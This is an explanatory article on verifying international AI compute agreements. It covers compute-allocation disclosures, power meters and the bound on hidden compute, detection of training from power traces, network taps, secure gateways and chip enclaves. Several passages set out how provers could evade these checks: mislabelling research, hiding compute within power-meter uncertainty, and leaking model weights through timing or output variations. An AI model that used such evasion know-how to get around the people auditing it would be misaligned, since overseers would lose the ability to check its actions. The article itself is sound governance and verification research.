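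The power to demand information matters most for auditing compute. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), providers have to keep records of how they made their estimate, and the Commission expects these to include the assumptions and uncertainties. An official could therefore ask where a utilisation figure came from. But the powers the Commission lists do not include entering a data centre or attaching a meter to a cluster, so officials would be checking one company document against another.

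As of December 2026, no demand for a provider's compute records is publicly known. The Commission must keep what it obtains confidential, so it may have made undisclosed requests. Its AI Office, which supervises providers, has also said it prefers close informal cooperation while a model is in training. Companies that have not signed the EU's code of practice can expect more requests, because the office knows less about how they comply.

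### Logging every workload

The EU rules do not count compute used for experiments that teach a company's staff better training methods. This is a large omission for anyone who wants to slow AI down. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that if governments delay training runs while this research continues, companies will accumulate unused improvements. Progress could then jump when the runs resume, and a rival could steal the improvements in the meantime. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He wants companies to publish regular, audited accounts of how they use all their compute, as a first step towards "pacing", or deliberately delaying more capable AI.

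*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which each company would keep a database of every job on its chips, recording the GPU-hours, type of chip, time and user. For research jobs, the database would also include the code, the datasets and which AI agent, if any, started the job. For jobs that serve customers, it would include the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trains on the result. The company would also keep transcripts, except where customers have an agreement that their data will not be stored.

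The company would then convert the hours into a common unit, such as the H100-equivalent, and use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into categories. Dean and Larsen define capabilities research as any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer. They include the coding agents that researchers use. The company would separately estimate how much compute was idle because of breakdowns, spare machines and newly delivered racks.

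The company would publish the resulting shares about every two weeks, with its conversion ratios, an estimate of the error, and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the non-capabilities category. Dean and Larsen want these disclosures to appear in documents where a false statement carries a penalty. They would start with the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, a California law, and move to financial reports as soon as possible. An independent auditor would verify each disclosure. The external auditors that companies must hire under the White House Accord could do this, although the accord does not require it.

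Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with a made-up company, before and after a slowdown:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the headline figures, a fall from 66% to 20%. (The 1% is the remainder after the published shares.) Most of the freed compute goes to customers, so the company can still earn money from its chips during a slowdown. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest a stricter cap of 15%. They roughly estimate that this cap, starting in January 2027, would lead to a one-year delay to the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

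A cap on a share of compute is weaker than a cap on an amount. Under a 20% cap, a company with 100,000 chips that used 66,000 of them for capabilities research would have to cut that to 20,000. But if it later expanded to 330,000 chips, it could use 66,000 again. A negotiator who wanted a lasting slowdown would have to lower the percentage as companies grew, or fix the limit in H100-equivalents.

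### How much an audit could miss

Dean and Larsen conclude that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies under a cap would have a strong incentive to get around it. They worry most that a company could benefit from work on chips outside its own records, or classify capabilities research as something else. Neither requires anyone to lie outright, since staff who want a project to go ahead may persuade themselves that it belongs in the permitted category. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or employees might deceive the executives. Dean and Larsen hope that legal liability would make chief executives and boards check their own figures carefully.

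The auditor also has to check for hidden compute, as Lifland points out. Logs are little help with this, because an unlogged job doesn't appear in them. The auditor needs evidence from outside the database, such as a chip register or power readings.

The random sample of 30 projects is a stronger check than it may look. Suppose a company has mislabelled a tenth of the compute that it reports as non-capabilities research. If the auditor picks projects in proportion to their compute, the chance that at least one of the 30 is mislabelled is

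$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$$

If the company has mislabelled only 2%, the chance is 45% for one disclosure and 91% over four. Recognising a mislabelled project from a short description is harder, especially if the company wrote the description. An auditor who could read the code, or rerun part of the job, would be much more likely to recognise one.

Dean and Larsen argue that, with further measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade the rules. This figure rests on their own assessment of how well the extra measures would work, not on a trial in which a company tried to hide work from auditors. To keep the error that low, auditors would have to both find nearly all of the company's compute and classify it correctly. Dean and Larsen say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

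Even if the 6% figure is right, it is a sizeable error for a large company. As a share of total compute, it means a company reporting 15% could be at 21%. For a company with 100,000 H100s, it amounts to 6,000 chips, which could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in five days and 10<sup>25</sup> in seven weeks. This error could hide a violation of the size that Baker and colleagues set out to detect. The method seems better suited to showing that a company has made a large cut, such as from 66% to 20%, than to enforcing a strict ban.

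### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely. They think the exact boundary matters little, provided that companies cannot use exempt work to make their AI much more capable. But somebody then has to judge how much a given safety project improves the company's models. A tool that finds mistakes in a model's reasoning, for example, could help safety researchers catch dangerous behaviour and also help their colleagues train a model that reasons better.

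Dean and Larsen apply the cap to all such mixed work, which closes an obvious loophole but will also limit some safety research.

An earlier AI Futures Project proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*, avoids some of these judgements. The group expects regulators to find the distinction very difficult, because companies know more about their own work and most research is probably a mixture. The proposal would instead require each company to use a minimum share of its compute for safety research and to publish the code and results. A company that used this share for capabilities research would pay the full cost and give the benefits to its competitors. The auditor would mainly have to check whether the work had been published, which is much easier than deciding what it was for.

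But companies would keep their best code out of any experiment they had to publish, which could make the safety research less relevant to their real systems. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a minimum of around 5%, allowing approved exceptions for sensitive code, and moving to perhaps 25% if the scheme works. Under an agreement between rival governments, anything a company published would also reach the other country, so a government that treated its AI research as a military secret would probably refuse to join.

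IFP, an American think tank, proposes a narrower cap, which would apply only to kinds of automated AI research that careful analysis shows to be severely risky, and only once they pass a threshold. Ordinary research would be exempt, but the parties would need to agree on a list of risky activities and keep it up to date. Another option is a deployment lag, which would let companies use a model for AI research only once it reached a certain age. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo judge a compute cap to be about as good as a lag or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Under a lag, auditors would still have to decide which uses of a model counted as AI research.

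OpenAI has suggested measuring a model's perplexity after its initial training instead of measuring compute, according to thezvi in *AI #196*. Perplexity is how poorly the model predicts the next piece of text. A fall in perplexity shows progress, whether it came from more chips or better methods. The parties would still have to agree on the test text and keep companies from training on it.

### Putting different chips on one scale

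Large AI companies use several types of chip, which do different amounts of computation in an hour. Under the EU's hardware formula, the provider averages the peak speeds of its chips. This is simple, but a chip's actual speed also depends on how quickly it can fetch data from memory and exchange data with other chips.

The weight given to each type of chip can affect the result more than everything the auditor checks. For example, a company might use 60,000 H100s for capabilities research and 40,000 newer chips to serve customers. Each newer chip performs arithmetic 2.5 times as fast as an H100 but fetches data from memory only 1.5 times as fast. If every chip counts the same, capabilities research accounts for 60% of the company's compute. Weighting by memory speed reduces this to 50%, and weighting by arithmetic speed reduces it to 37.5%. All three figures come from the same accurate records,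 yet they differ by far more than 6 percentage points.

Either weighting is defensible, because training tends to depend more on arithmetic and serving customers more on memory. A company under a cap would argue for whichever gave it the lower share. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their conversion ratios, so outsiders could at least redo the calculation. For a treaty, the two governments would have to fix the ratios in advance and add new ones whenever a manufacturer released a new chip. Each government would know which chips its own companies owned and would bargain for ratios that favored those companies.

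One way to make this more reliable is to standardise telemetry, the readings that chips already produce about their power use, clock speed, temperature and memory. Under a 2026 proposal, a shared measurement body would collect these readings from known AI jobs on many kinds of hardware and use them to develop common standards. If the same job ran on two types of chip, experts could derive a conversion ratio from measurements instead of arguing over the manufacturers' specifications. When the operator is honest, software can often also use the readings to tell training from other work without seeing the model or its data.

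Publicly funded clusters would be a good place to start collecting records, because their operators can say openly what each job was. Switzerland's Alps cluster, for example, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips and has trained Apertus, a model whose weights and training data are public. An archive of such records would show what normal work looks like and give researchers something to test their methods on.

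Voluntary telemetry would do little to catch a dishonest company. The operators who cause concern do not volunteer their data, and telemetry comes from software that the operator controls. Verifiers cannot yet reliably tell whether a company has forged the readings or replayed them from an earlier job. Researchers have proposed secure channels to carry the readings from the chip to the verifier. Until these work, telemetry can give the parties a common unit, but they will need instruments outside the company's control to check the readings.

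## Power meters on AI clusters and what they can prove

A power meter on the cable that feeds a server is outside the operator's control. The chips cannot run without electricity, and the reading never passes through software that the operator could alter. In 2025, Baker and colleagues proposed power meters and other physical sensors as one of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement. Owners could fit the meters to existing data centres, for example on the power distribution unit that supplies each server. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden power cables and unmetered backup generators, and could compare the readings with the heat the building gives off.

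Data centre operators are used to electricity meters, which reveal little about a model when sampled slowly but can reveal more when sampled quickly. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) lists studies in which researchers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and even its weights. An agreement should therefore set a maximum sampling rate as well as a minimum.

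Hardly anyone had tested what a power meter on an AI cluster can prove until 2026. The results so far are discouraging for measuring how much computation ran, but rather better for identifying what kind.

### From watts to operations

To estimate compute from power, the verifier adds up the power over the audit period to get the total energy, subtracts the energy that the equipment uses without computing anything, and divides by the energy cost of one operation:

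$$\text{operations} = \frac{E - E_0}{r}$$

Here $E$ is the total energy in joules, $E_0$ is the overhead, and $r$ is the energy per operation.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examine each part of this calculation. The total energy is the easiest part. They assume a perfect meter, because random noise averages out over a long period if the meter covers every cable and nobody has tampered with it. The overhead is less certain, because the operator controls the fans, the clock speed and the idle states. In their tests, an idle A100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2020, drew from 63 to 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing.

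The energy per operation is the least reliable part of the estimate. It depends on the number format, the values being multiplied, how far the data have to travel, and the voltage. In these tests, one operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a 25-fold range. Most of the range came from the number format, which other instruments might be able to check. But even when every operation used 16-bit numbers, the energy still varied from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, so the same energy reading could correspond to twice as much work. Seismologists had a similar problem estimating the yield of nuclear tests, because an explosion shakes the ground differently in different kinds of rock.

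### Deriving β

Kimpson and colleagues use β for the largest hidden computation that a power trace cannot exclude, expressed as a fraction of the machine's capacity. Capacity here means the work the machine could do in the whole period at its theoretical peak speed in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, a prover could hide a tenth of that capacity without making the energy total look suspicious.

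Suppose the prover declares $C$ operations, and another instrument has confirmed that they really took place, which a power meter cannot do. An honest prover might have used as much as $r_{\text{high}}$ joules for each operation, with the overhead at its highest. The verifier cannot raise an alarm below that total without accusing some honest provers. But the declared work might really have cost only $r_{\text{low}}$ per operation, with the overhead at its lowest. The prover could spend the difference on undeclared work:

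$$\text{spare energy} = (r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,C + \Delta E_0$$

where $\Delta E_0$ is the gap between the highest and lowest overhead. Dividing by $r_{\text{hidden}}$, the lowest possible cost of a hidden operation, gives the number of operations that this energy could buy. Dividing again by the capacity, $C_{\max}$, turns the number into a fraction:

$$\beta_{\text{energy}} = \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,C + \Delta E_0}{r_{\text{hidden}}\,C_{\max}}$$

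The more work the prover declares, the more spare energy there could be. Declared work also takes time, however, and the hidden work has to fit into whatever time remains. If the declared work fills a fraction $h$ of the capacity, then

$$\beta_{\text{time}} = \gamma\,(1 - h)$$

where $\gamma$ is the peak speed of the hidden work's number format divided by that of the declared one. β is the smaller of the two limits, and the verifier has to plan for the value of $h$ that makes it largest.

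For an A100 with declared 16-bit work, the measurements give $\beta_{\text{energy}} = 2.14h + 0.26$. The chip performs 8-bit integer operations at twice its 16-bit speed, so $\beta_{\text{time}} = 2(1 - h)$. Both limits equal 1.16 when the declared work fills 42% of the capacity.

This is also how β can exceed 1, because capacity is counted in 16-bit operations but the hidden work may use the faster 8-bit format. In the remaining 58% of the time, the chip could complete 1.16 times as many 8-bit operations as it could 16-bit operations in the whole period. Without a meter, β could reach 2 if an apparently idle chip did hidden 8-bit work throughout, so the meter removes less than half of the uncertainty.

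### The A100 tests

To measure this energy use, Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications, because the number of operations can be calculated exactly from the size of the matrices. They tried 60 combinations of number format, memory use and data. They also measured the chip in five idle states, and recorded how much total energy use rose as they added work to a fixed ten-second period. In that last test, each extra 8-bit integer operation used about half a picojoule.

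The figure of 1.16 is deliberately cautious. It assumes that every uncertain quantity simultaneously takes the value most helpful to a cheating prover, which may be impossible for any real program. The researchers therefore also tried to hide work in practice. They compared the energy of an honest run with that of a run containing undeclared computation, and counted the second as undetected if its energy stayed within the honest run's normal variation. The largest hidden load that passed was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, and it passed narrowly. The formula would have allowed 0.72 at the same level of declared work.

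So the real worst case for a verifier who has only a meter and a check on the number format appears to lie between 0.41 and 1.16. Even the lower figure is poor, and the 5% error invented for the earlier power-meter example was far too low. That example also assumed random errors, which averaging reduces. A longer audit does not reduce β, because the prover can keep exploiting the same uncertainty.

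### What the verifier must be granted

Kimpson and colleagues then calculate how far β would fall if the verifier knew more. Their lowest figure, 0.059, requires all of the following:

- The declared work really ran, in the declared number format.
- The verifier can observe the chips' clock speed and memory use.
- The verifier can re-execute the declared work on its own hardware and predict its energy cost on the prover's to within 0.05 picojoules per operation.
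- Any hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as the AI workloads that the researchers measured.
- The prover's chips are warm and loaded with data throughout, so their overhead cannot be that of a cold chip.

With the first three conditions met, β falls to 0.34. The clock speed matters a great deal because it determines the voltage and hence the energy per operation. A verifier who could re-execute the work but couldn't observe the clock would have a β of about 1. Operators could lock the clock by policy, chips could report it securely, or an antenna beside the rack might pick it up, but Kimpson and colleagues say that none of these methods is ready for use. The 0.05 picojoule gap is also an assumption. If the verifier's hardware came from a different manufacturer, the gap might be 0.2 picojoules, which would make β about 0.54.

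The assumption about how much energy hidden work uses brings the largest proportional fall, from 0.34 to 0.071. The operations that used the least energy in the tests produced nothing useful, so the researchers replaced their energy figure with that of a real AI workload, one layer of an open language model processing text, which used about five times as much energy per operation. They measured only two configurations and do not claim that all useful work uses this much energy. An inspector cannot confirm the assumption, because it concerns undeclared work.

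The condition about warm chips produces the final reduction in β, from 0.071 to 0.059. Most of the remaining β comes from uncertainty about the overhead. A trusted device that reported the overhead directly could halve β again, to 0.030.

### A cluster that can do 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP

Suppose a cluster can perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in an audit period, and an agreement bans training runs above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. About 41,000 A100s running at their theoretical peak for 90 days could perform that much. If β is the same for the whole cluster as for one chip, the prover could hide β times 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Each row of the table except the second adds a condition to those above it.

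| Conditions | β | Compute that could stay hidden | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power readings, and proof that the declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 | 1.16 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 11.6 times |
| Largest amount hidden in a test under those conditions | 0.41 | 4.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 4.1 times |
| Clock speed and memory use observed, declared work re-executed | 0.34 | 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 3.4 times |
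| Hidden work assumed to cost as much as the measured AI workloads | 0.071 | 7.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 0.71 times |
| Chips assumed to be warm | 0.059 | 5.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 0.59 times |

The first figure is enough for eleven banned runs, while the last is too little for one. The meter is the same in every row, so its usefulness depends on what the parties agree to allow and assume. If the prover refused to share clock readings as too intrusive, the verifier could not use the meter to enforce the limit.

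Each party would probably argue for the assumptions that suit it, and both could cite the same paper. A prover gains from a low β because it can then claim that a power meter is enough and refuse network taps or inspections. A verifier that wants those extra checks would insist on the high figure.

The table counts 8-bit integer operations as FLOP. Kimpson and colleagues think it highly likely that hidden training of a frontier model would use 16-bit numbers. If the parties accepted this, β would fall to 0.66 in the first row and would be 0.23 with re-execution and clock readings. The corresponding totals, 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 2.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, would still exceed the limit.

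Even at 0.059, a prover could hide 5.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in one audit period and the same amount in the next, which together would exceed the limit. More frequent audits wouldn't help, because the prover could hide proportionally less in each period but would have more periods. The verifier would have to set a lower limit for each period or combine the meter with another instrument. Under the MIRI draft's ban on runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a prover with a cluster of this size could hide almost six banned runs per period in the best case.

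### Telling training from other work

If an agreement allows a cluster only to serve customers, a verifier may not need to know how much computation it did, only whether any training took place. The UN Scientific Advisory Board judged in 2025 that a power meter cannot verify anything internal to the computation. That judgement now looks too pessimistic on this point.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip. They made 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. They then tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The software detected at least 99% of the disguised recordings for three of the methods. For the fourth, it detected 48% to 88%, depending on the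 model, until they added a special rule that raised this to at least 98%. An auditor would need physical access to install such a probe, and probably a continuous presence on site.

Meters on the whole building would be much less intrusive. Chips that train a model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and their power draw rises and falls accordingly. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method of following this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run. It needs a meter much faster than an ordinary billing meter, taking at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When the averaging time rose to one second, detection fell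 to 32%.

If 1% of five-minute recordings raised a false alarm, there would be about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the evidence from a whole day, with a target of one false alarm in a thousand days. The most effective disguise they tried still escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs, and in nearly all of those, longer monitoring would not have helped. But in a small training test, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to reach the same result.

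All these power traces came from a simulation. The researchers based the training part on published measurements but had to devise the inference part themselves. Innocent work, such as running a large batch of evaluations, can also draw power in a regular rhythm. Batteries that smooth the load for the grid could remove the rhythm altogether, so the agreement would have to place the meter between the batteries and the chips.

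A second approach is to record what the declared work looks like and flag anything different. Scher and Thiergart proposed this in 2024, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested it on one H200 running a small language model. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training mixed with declared inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, a small sample in which the chip was idle for all but about half an hour. If that rate held for 10,000 chips with a probe on each, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

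The recordings of declared work are the weak point. When Kimpson left a type of declared work out of them, the monitor raised constant alarms, so the mistake was obvious. But the monitor learns what declared work looks like from one set of recordings and takes its alarm level from another. When Kimpson included idle periods only in the second set, the idle periods scored as unusual and raised the alarm level so far that the monitor raised no alarms and missed all 188 episodes. Training that runs while the verifier makes the recordings can have the same effect. Kimpson concludes that the verifier must control the recording, repeat it on several days, and regularly test the monitor with known training that closely resembles the declared work. Each of these requirements would need its own clause, because the verifier would be deciding what ran on the prover's chips.

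An alarm from this monitor means only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be an innocent software change. The monitor suits an agreement that requires provers to declare everything they run. If an agreement allows some training below a threshold, detecting training isn't enough to show a violation, and the verifier must still measure how much training took place.

### What one type of chip can show

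The 0.41 result shows that power readings alone cannot enforce a strict compute limit on A100s. The other figures for β also apply only to the A100. The researchers repeated the measurements on three more A100s, and the results agreed to within 2–3%, so a verifier could probably use figures from one A100 to check another. Nobody has tested how well the figures transfer to different chips, cooling systems or internal software.

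The true worst case could exceed 1.16. The researchers could not control the clock speed, so they never measured the effect of voltage, which they estimate could change the energy per operation by a factor of 1.5. They also read the energy from a counter inside the chip. An external meter would also count the energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion, which would make the overhead less certain. In a real cluster, the prover could choose how to spread the declared work over thousands of chips, and Kimpson and colleagues have not yet worked out β for that case.

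Newer chips would need their own measurements for every number format. Some support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the A100 does not, so it is less safe to assume that hidden training on them would use 16-bit numbers. The United States would want the same measurements for chips designed in China, and would have to obtain samples or trust Chinese figures.

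## Network taps and who may build them

A power meter can show that a chip did undeclared work, but not what the work was. The data passing through a cluster's cables reveal much more about the work, and a network tap copies them so that a verifier can check them later. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, makes taps the main instrument of an inspection system for rival governments. The system is meant for rules such as a ban on using an approved model for fraud. Enforcing these rules requires evidence about individual pieces of work, which a total in FLOP can't provide.

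Taps are ordinary equipment in other industries. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange, uses 60 devices to copy and time-stamp the traffic on its network, and about 100 American telecoms providers have probes for lawful interception. Nobody worries much about which country made the chips in those devices. But a tap in an AI cluster would handle unencrypted customer messages and company secrets, and a hostile government would have to trust its output. Most of the design effort goes into making such a device acceptable to both sides.

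### One request through the system

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot a question. The chips that run the chatbot sit in a monitored unit, a group of servers that can exchange data with the outside only over tapped cables. The question arrives on one of these cables. The model generates its answer token by token, and the tokens leave on the same cable, usually wrapped in short text records that also contain details such as the model's name.

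An optical splitter in the cable sends part of the light to the tap, which receives a copy of the question and the answer along with everything else on the cable, including staff logins, file transfers and other customers' traffic. The tap groups packets, the small units into which networks divide data, without picking out individual requests, so a group may start halfway through one answer and end halfway through another. The tap then computes a hash of each group's contents, which serves as the commitment. Cankaya prefers this crude method because a chip that never interprets the contents can be very simple, and nobody needs to be able to reprogram it.

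The tap sends its hashes over a single fibre. A second splitter divides the signal so that the prover and the verifier receive the same hashes at almost the same time, and each records when they arrive. The tap doesn't send its own timestamps, because nobody could check the last digits of a very precise timestamp, and a rigged tap could use those digits to leak secrets.

The verifier stores the hashes. The prover stores the plain data and recomputes the hashes from it to confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The prover also writes a manifest, which lists what each range of hashes covers, such as the answer to a certain request or a file download. The verifier does not have to believe the manifest, but can use it to target checks much better. Without one, the verifier would have to demand long stretches of traffic and hope that they included complete files.

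Months later, the verifier can pick any hash and require the prover to feed the matching data into secure equipment inside the prover's own building. The equipment re-runs the work and checks it against the rules. A prover that cannot produce matching data fails the check.

### How much to store and how much to hash at once

The prover has to keep the plain data for as long as the agreement requires. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate the volume for a data centre with 100,000 chips that does nothing but serve customers. They assume that each chip generates 2,000 tokens a second and that every token travels in its own 200-byte record:

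$$100{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 200 = 4 \times 10^{10} \text{ bytes per second}$$

That is 40 gigabytes a second, or 1.26 × 10<sup>18</sup> bytes a year. Storing a year's data would take 45,000 hard disks of 28 terabytes each and cost about €22.5 million. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, since putting several tokens in each record and compressing the data could reduce the volume by orders of magnitude.

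The amount of data each hash covers is a more delicate choice. Although nobody can reverse a hash, anyone can guess the input, hash the guess and compare the results. If a hash covered a single token in a standard record, the verifier would need at most about 200,000 guesses, one for each token in a typical model's vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip working for a month could find almost any meaningful phrase of fewer than seven tokens. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each record or hashing about a hundred packets together.

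If groups were so large that one hash covered a month of traffic, settling a single query would require the prover to hand over a month of data and the inspectors' equipment to re-execute a month of work. The prover and verifier must also agree on one fixed scheme for grouping traffic, or they would compute different hashes from the same traffic.

### Why neither side trusts the other's chips

A tap built by the prover could hash invented traffic, and one built by the verifier could send out customers' messages or a model's weights, so neither side would trust the other to build it. Baker and colleagues suggested an open design vetted by both sides. This would probably expose a hidden antenna, but sabotage inside a chip can be far subtler. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only its doping, the traces of other elements that give silicon its electrical properties. Because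 the chip's parts and layout stayed the same, the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

Ilhan and colleagues concluded in a 2026 survey that no single technique for checking a chip's design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Owners cannot patch flaws in either after installing the chip. Nuclear arms control researchers have worked on jointly trusted electronics for three decades and, according to Cankaya and colleagues, have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

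Modern fibre links are so fast that a tap needs a sophisticated processor just to turn flashes of light back into bits. Cankaya therefore recommends that researchers put much less effort into developing complex chips that two rival states could both trust, and look for ways to do without them.

### Each side checks what the other's device emits

In the proposed design, the verifier builds the tap and relies on its hashes. The prover doesn't have to know what is inside the tap as long as it knows exactly what comes out. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the prover a copy of every hash to compare with its own calculation.

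A rigged tap could still send the correct hashes while hiding a second message in the timing or physical properties of the light. To prevent this, the prover adds its own relay, which converts the light into an electrical signal and then sends the same hashes on as new light, at times the tap does not control. So that the verifier can detect whether the relay has altered the hashes, another splitter after the relay returns a copy of its output to the tap, which compares the copy with what it originally sent.

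Each side uses its own processors, and the only parts that both must inspect are optical ones such as splitters and one-way links. The simplest splitter is two glass fibres fused together. It contains no electronics, and an inspector can check it with a microscope. If a proper inspection would destroy the part, either side should be able to pull it out without notice, send it to a laboratory and plug in a replacement.

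I would expect a negotiator's first questions to concern breakdowns.

If the tap finds that the relay has changed a hash, it has to alert the verifier, but its messages normally pass through that relay. Cankaya lists a secure alarm channel among the unsolved problems. The verifier would notice if the hashes stopped arriving, but the prover could blame a faulty cable. The agreement would have to state how long an interruption may last and who repairs the link. It should probably also require the parties to destroy worn-out taps on site, since a tap that had secretly stored plain data could be used to take that data out of the building.

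The arrangement depends on guards, cameras and inspections to stop anyone from swapping devices or laying an extra cable. Cankaya argues that these defences need not be perfect, because a government that wants to cheat in secret fails if it is caught once. The argument is reasonable but has two weaknesses, which the paper acknowledges. An attacker can rehearse on a replica until a method works reliably, although a real attempt would still have to defeat every layer at once. A cheat can also blame a malfunction, because a stray cosmic ray might cause a single mismatched hash. The parties would need to know how often the equipment produces mismatches without any cheating, and nobody can measure that until the equipment exists.

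### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

The June 2026 paper by Cankaya and colleagues applies the same principles to a device they call a Secure Gateway. They place it on the link between the data centre and the outside world, just inside the point where the operator removes the encryption that protects internet traffic, so that it can hash readable data. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the gateway hashes the encrypted version and the prover keeps the keys for later checks. A large site would probably need many gateways, perhaps one for every few thousand chips.

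A simple tap only observes traffic, whereas all traffic has to pass through the gateway, which removes possible hidden messages. Every packet carries a header, a set of technical labels that guide it through the network. Some of these labels are arbitrary numbers, and whoever chooses them could use them to encode a message, so the gateway replaces them with random ones. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message either.

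Neither party can be allowed to choose the random numbers alone, so they generate them together. Suppose the prover's device picks 0110 and the verifier's picks 1011. Each first sends the other a commitment to its number, which prevents it from changing the number after seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway compares them digit by digit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ, which gives 1101. If either number was truly random, the result is random too. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk beforehand, so the procedure doesn't slow down the traffic.

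The gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the cluster, though it cannot stop a prover from running that work. Its detection limit is therefore measured in bits per second rather than FLOP. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold secret communication below a few thousand bits per second than to eliminate it. At 1,000 bits per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leave the cluster, but a page of text would take 24 seconds. Such a limit would keep a secretly trained model inside but would do little against a hidden research project whose valuable result was a short answer. To catch that kind of project, the verifier would need other instruments that detect the work itself.

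The gateway is still far from that limit. A model's output can vary slightly in ways that re-execution cannot fully explain, and a prover could hide information in these variations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a prover could use them to move a one-terabyte model out of a very large cluster in under three days. Closing this gap depends mainly on making AI output exactly reproducible.

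### What engineers have built so far

The gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 million bits a second. The 100,000-chip data centre in the storage estimate would send out 320 billion bits a second, roughly 8,000 times as many. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the engineers' time. One AI server, one gateway and one server for the checks would be enough for a first test.

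Most of the components have been shown to work separately. Researchers at Rice University reprogrammed a commercial network switch to clean traffic in much the same way, at 100 billion bits a second. Hashing at the necessary speed would, by the paper's estimate, take up about 13% of a $4,000 FPGA, a type of chip whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. FPGAs suit this task because a saboteur at the factory cannot know in advance what the circuits will do. But nobody has built the traffic-cleaning part as fixed FPGA circuits, which a treaty would probably require, and no team of professional attackers has tried to defeat the complete system.

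Amodo Design, an engineering company, has compared several types of tap for reliability, delay and loss of light. It is now investigating whether splitters work on the fastest cables in AI clusters, since every splitter diverts some of the light and leaves less for the receiver at the far end. The result will determine whether inspectors can tap the links between chips quickly and at a reasonable price, or only the slower links to the outside. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), an August article in TIME, describes a small group of engineers working on such technology.

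### The case for monitoring inside the chip

Other specialists would rather collect evidence from the chips that run the computation. Chips from Intel, AMD and Nvidia already include a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot easily interfere with. The hardware can compute a fingerprint of a program running there and sign it with a cryptographic key. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says in the Center for Humane Technology interview *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them* that operators who want to prove something about their work can often do so with the chips they have. She adds that methods for turning these signatures into useful evidence are still at an early stage.

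Tim Fist of IFP argues in the same interview that the supply chain makes such methods practical. TSMC dominates manufacturing, and he estimates that Nvidia designs around 90% of the world's AI chips and that large American cloud companies use some 70% of them. A few firms could therefore introduce a design change that reached most new chips. Enclaves would also spare the parties much of the equipment that taps need, such as extra fibres, relays and thousands of disks.

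For an American regulator that wants to check American companies, this may well be the better option. Between rivals, the concentrated supply chain is also a reason for suspicion. China would have to trust signatures from chips that an American company designed, and the United States would have to trust the enclaves in Chinese chips. Cankaya doubts that governments will trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign intelligence services, let alone those of the suppliers' home countries. New chips also take years to develop, whereas engineers could add taps to existing clusters, whoever made the chips.

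A signature also covers only the work the operator chose to run in the enclave. It is good evidence for a claim such as "this approved model produced this answer", but it cannot rule out that the same chip did something else an hour later. An agreement would have to require signatures for all work and give the verifier an independent way to detect unsigned work. Taps similarly miss any data that never crosses a tapped cable.

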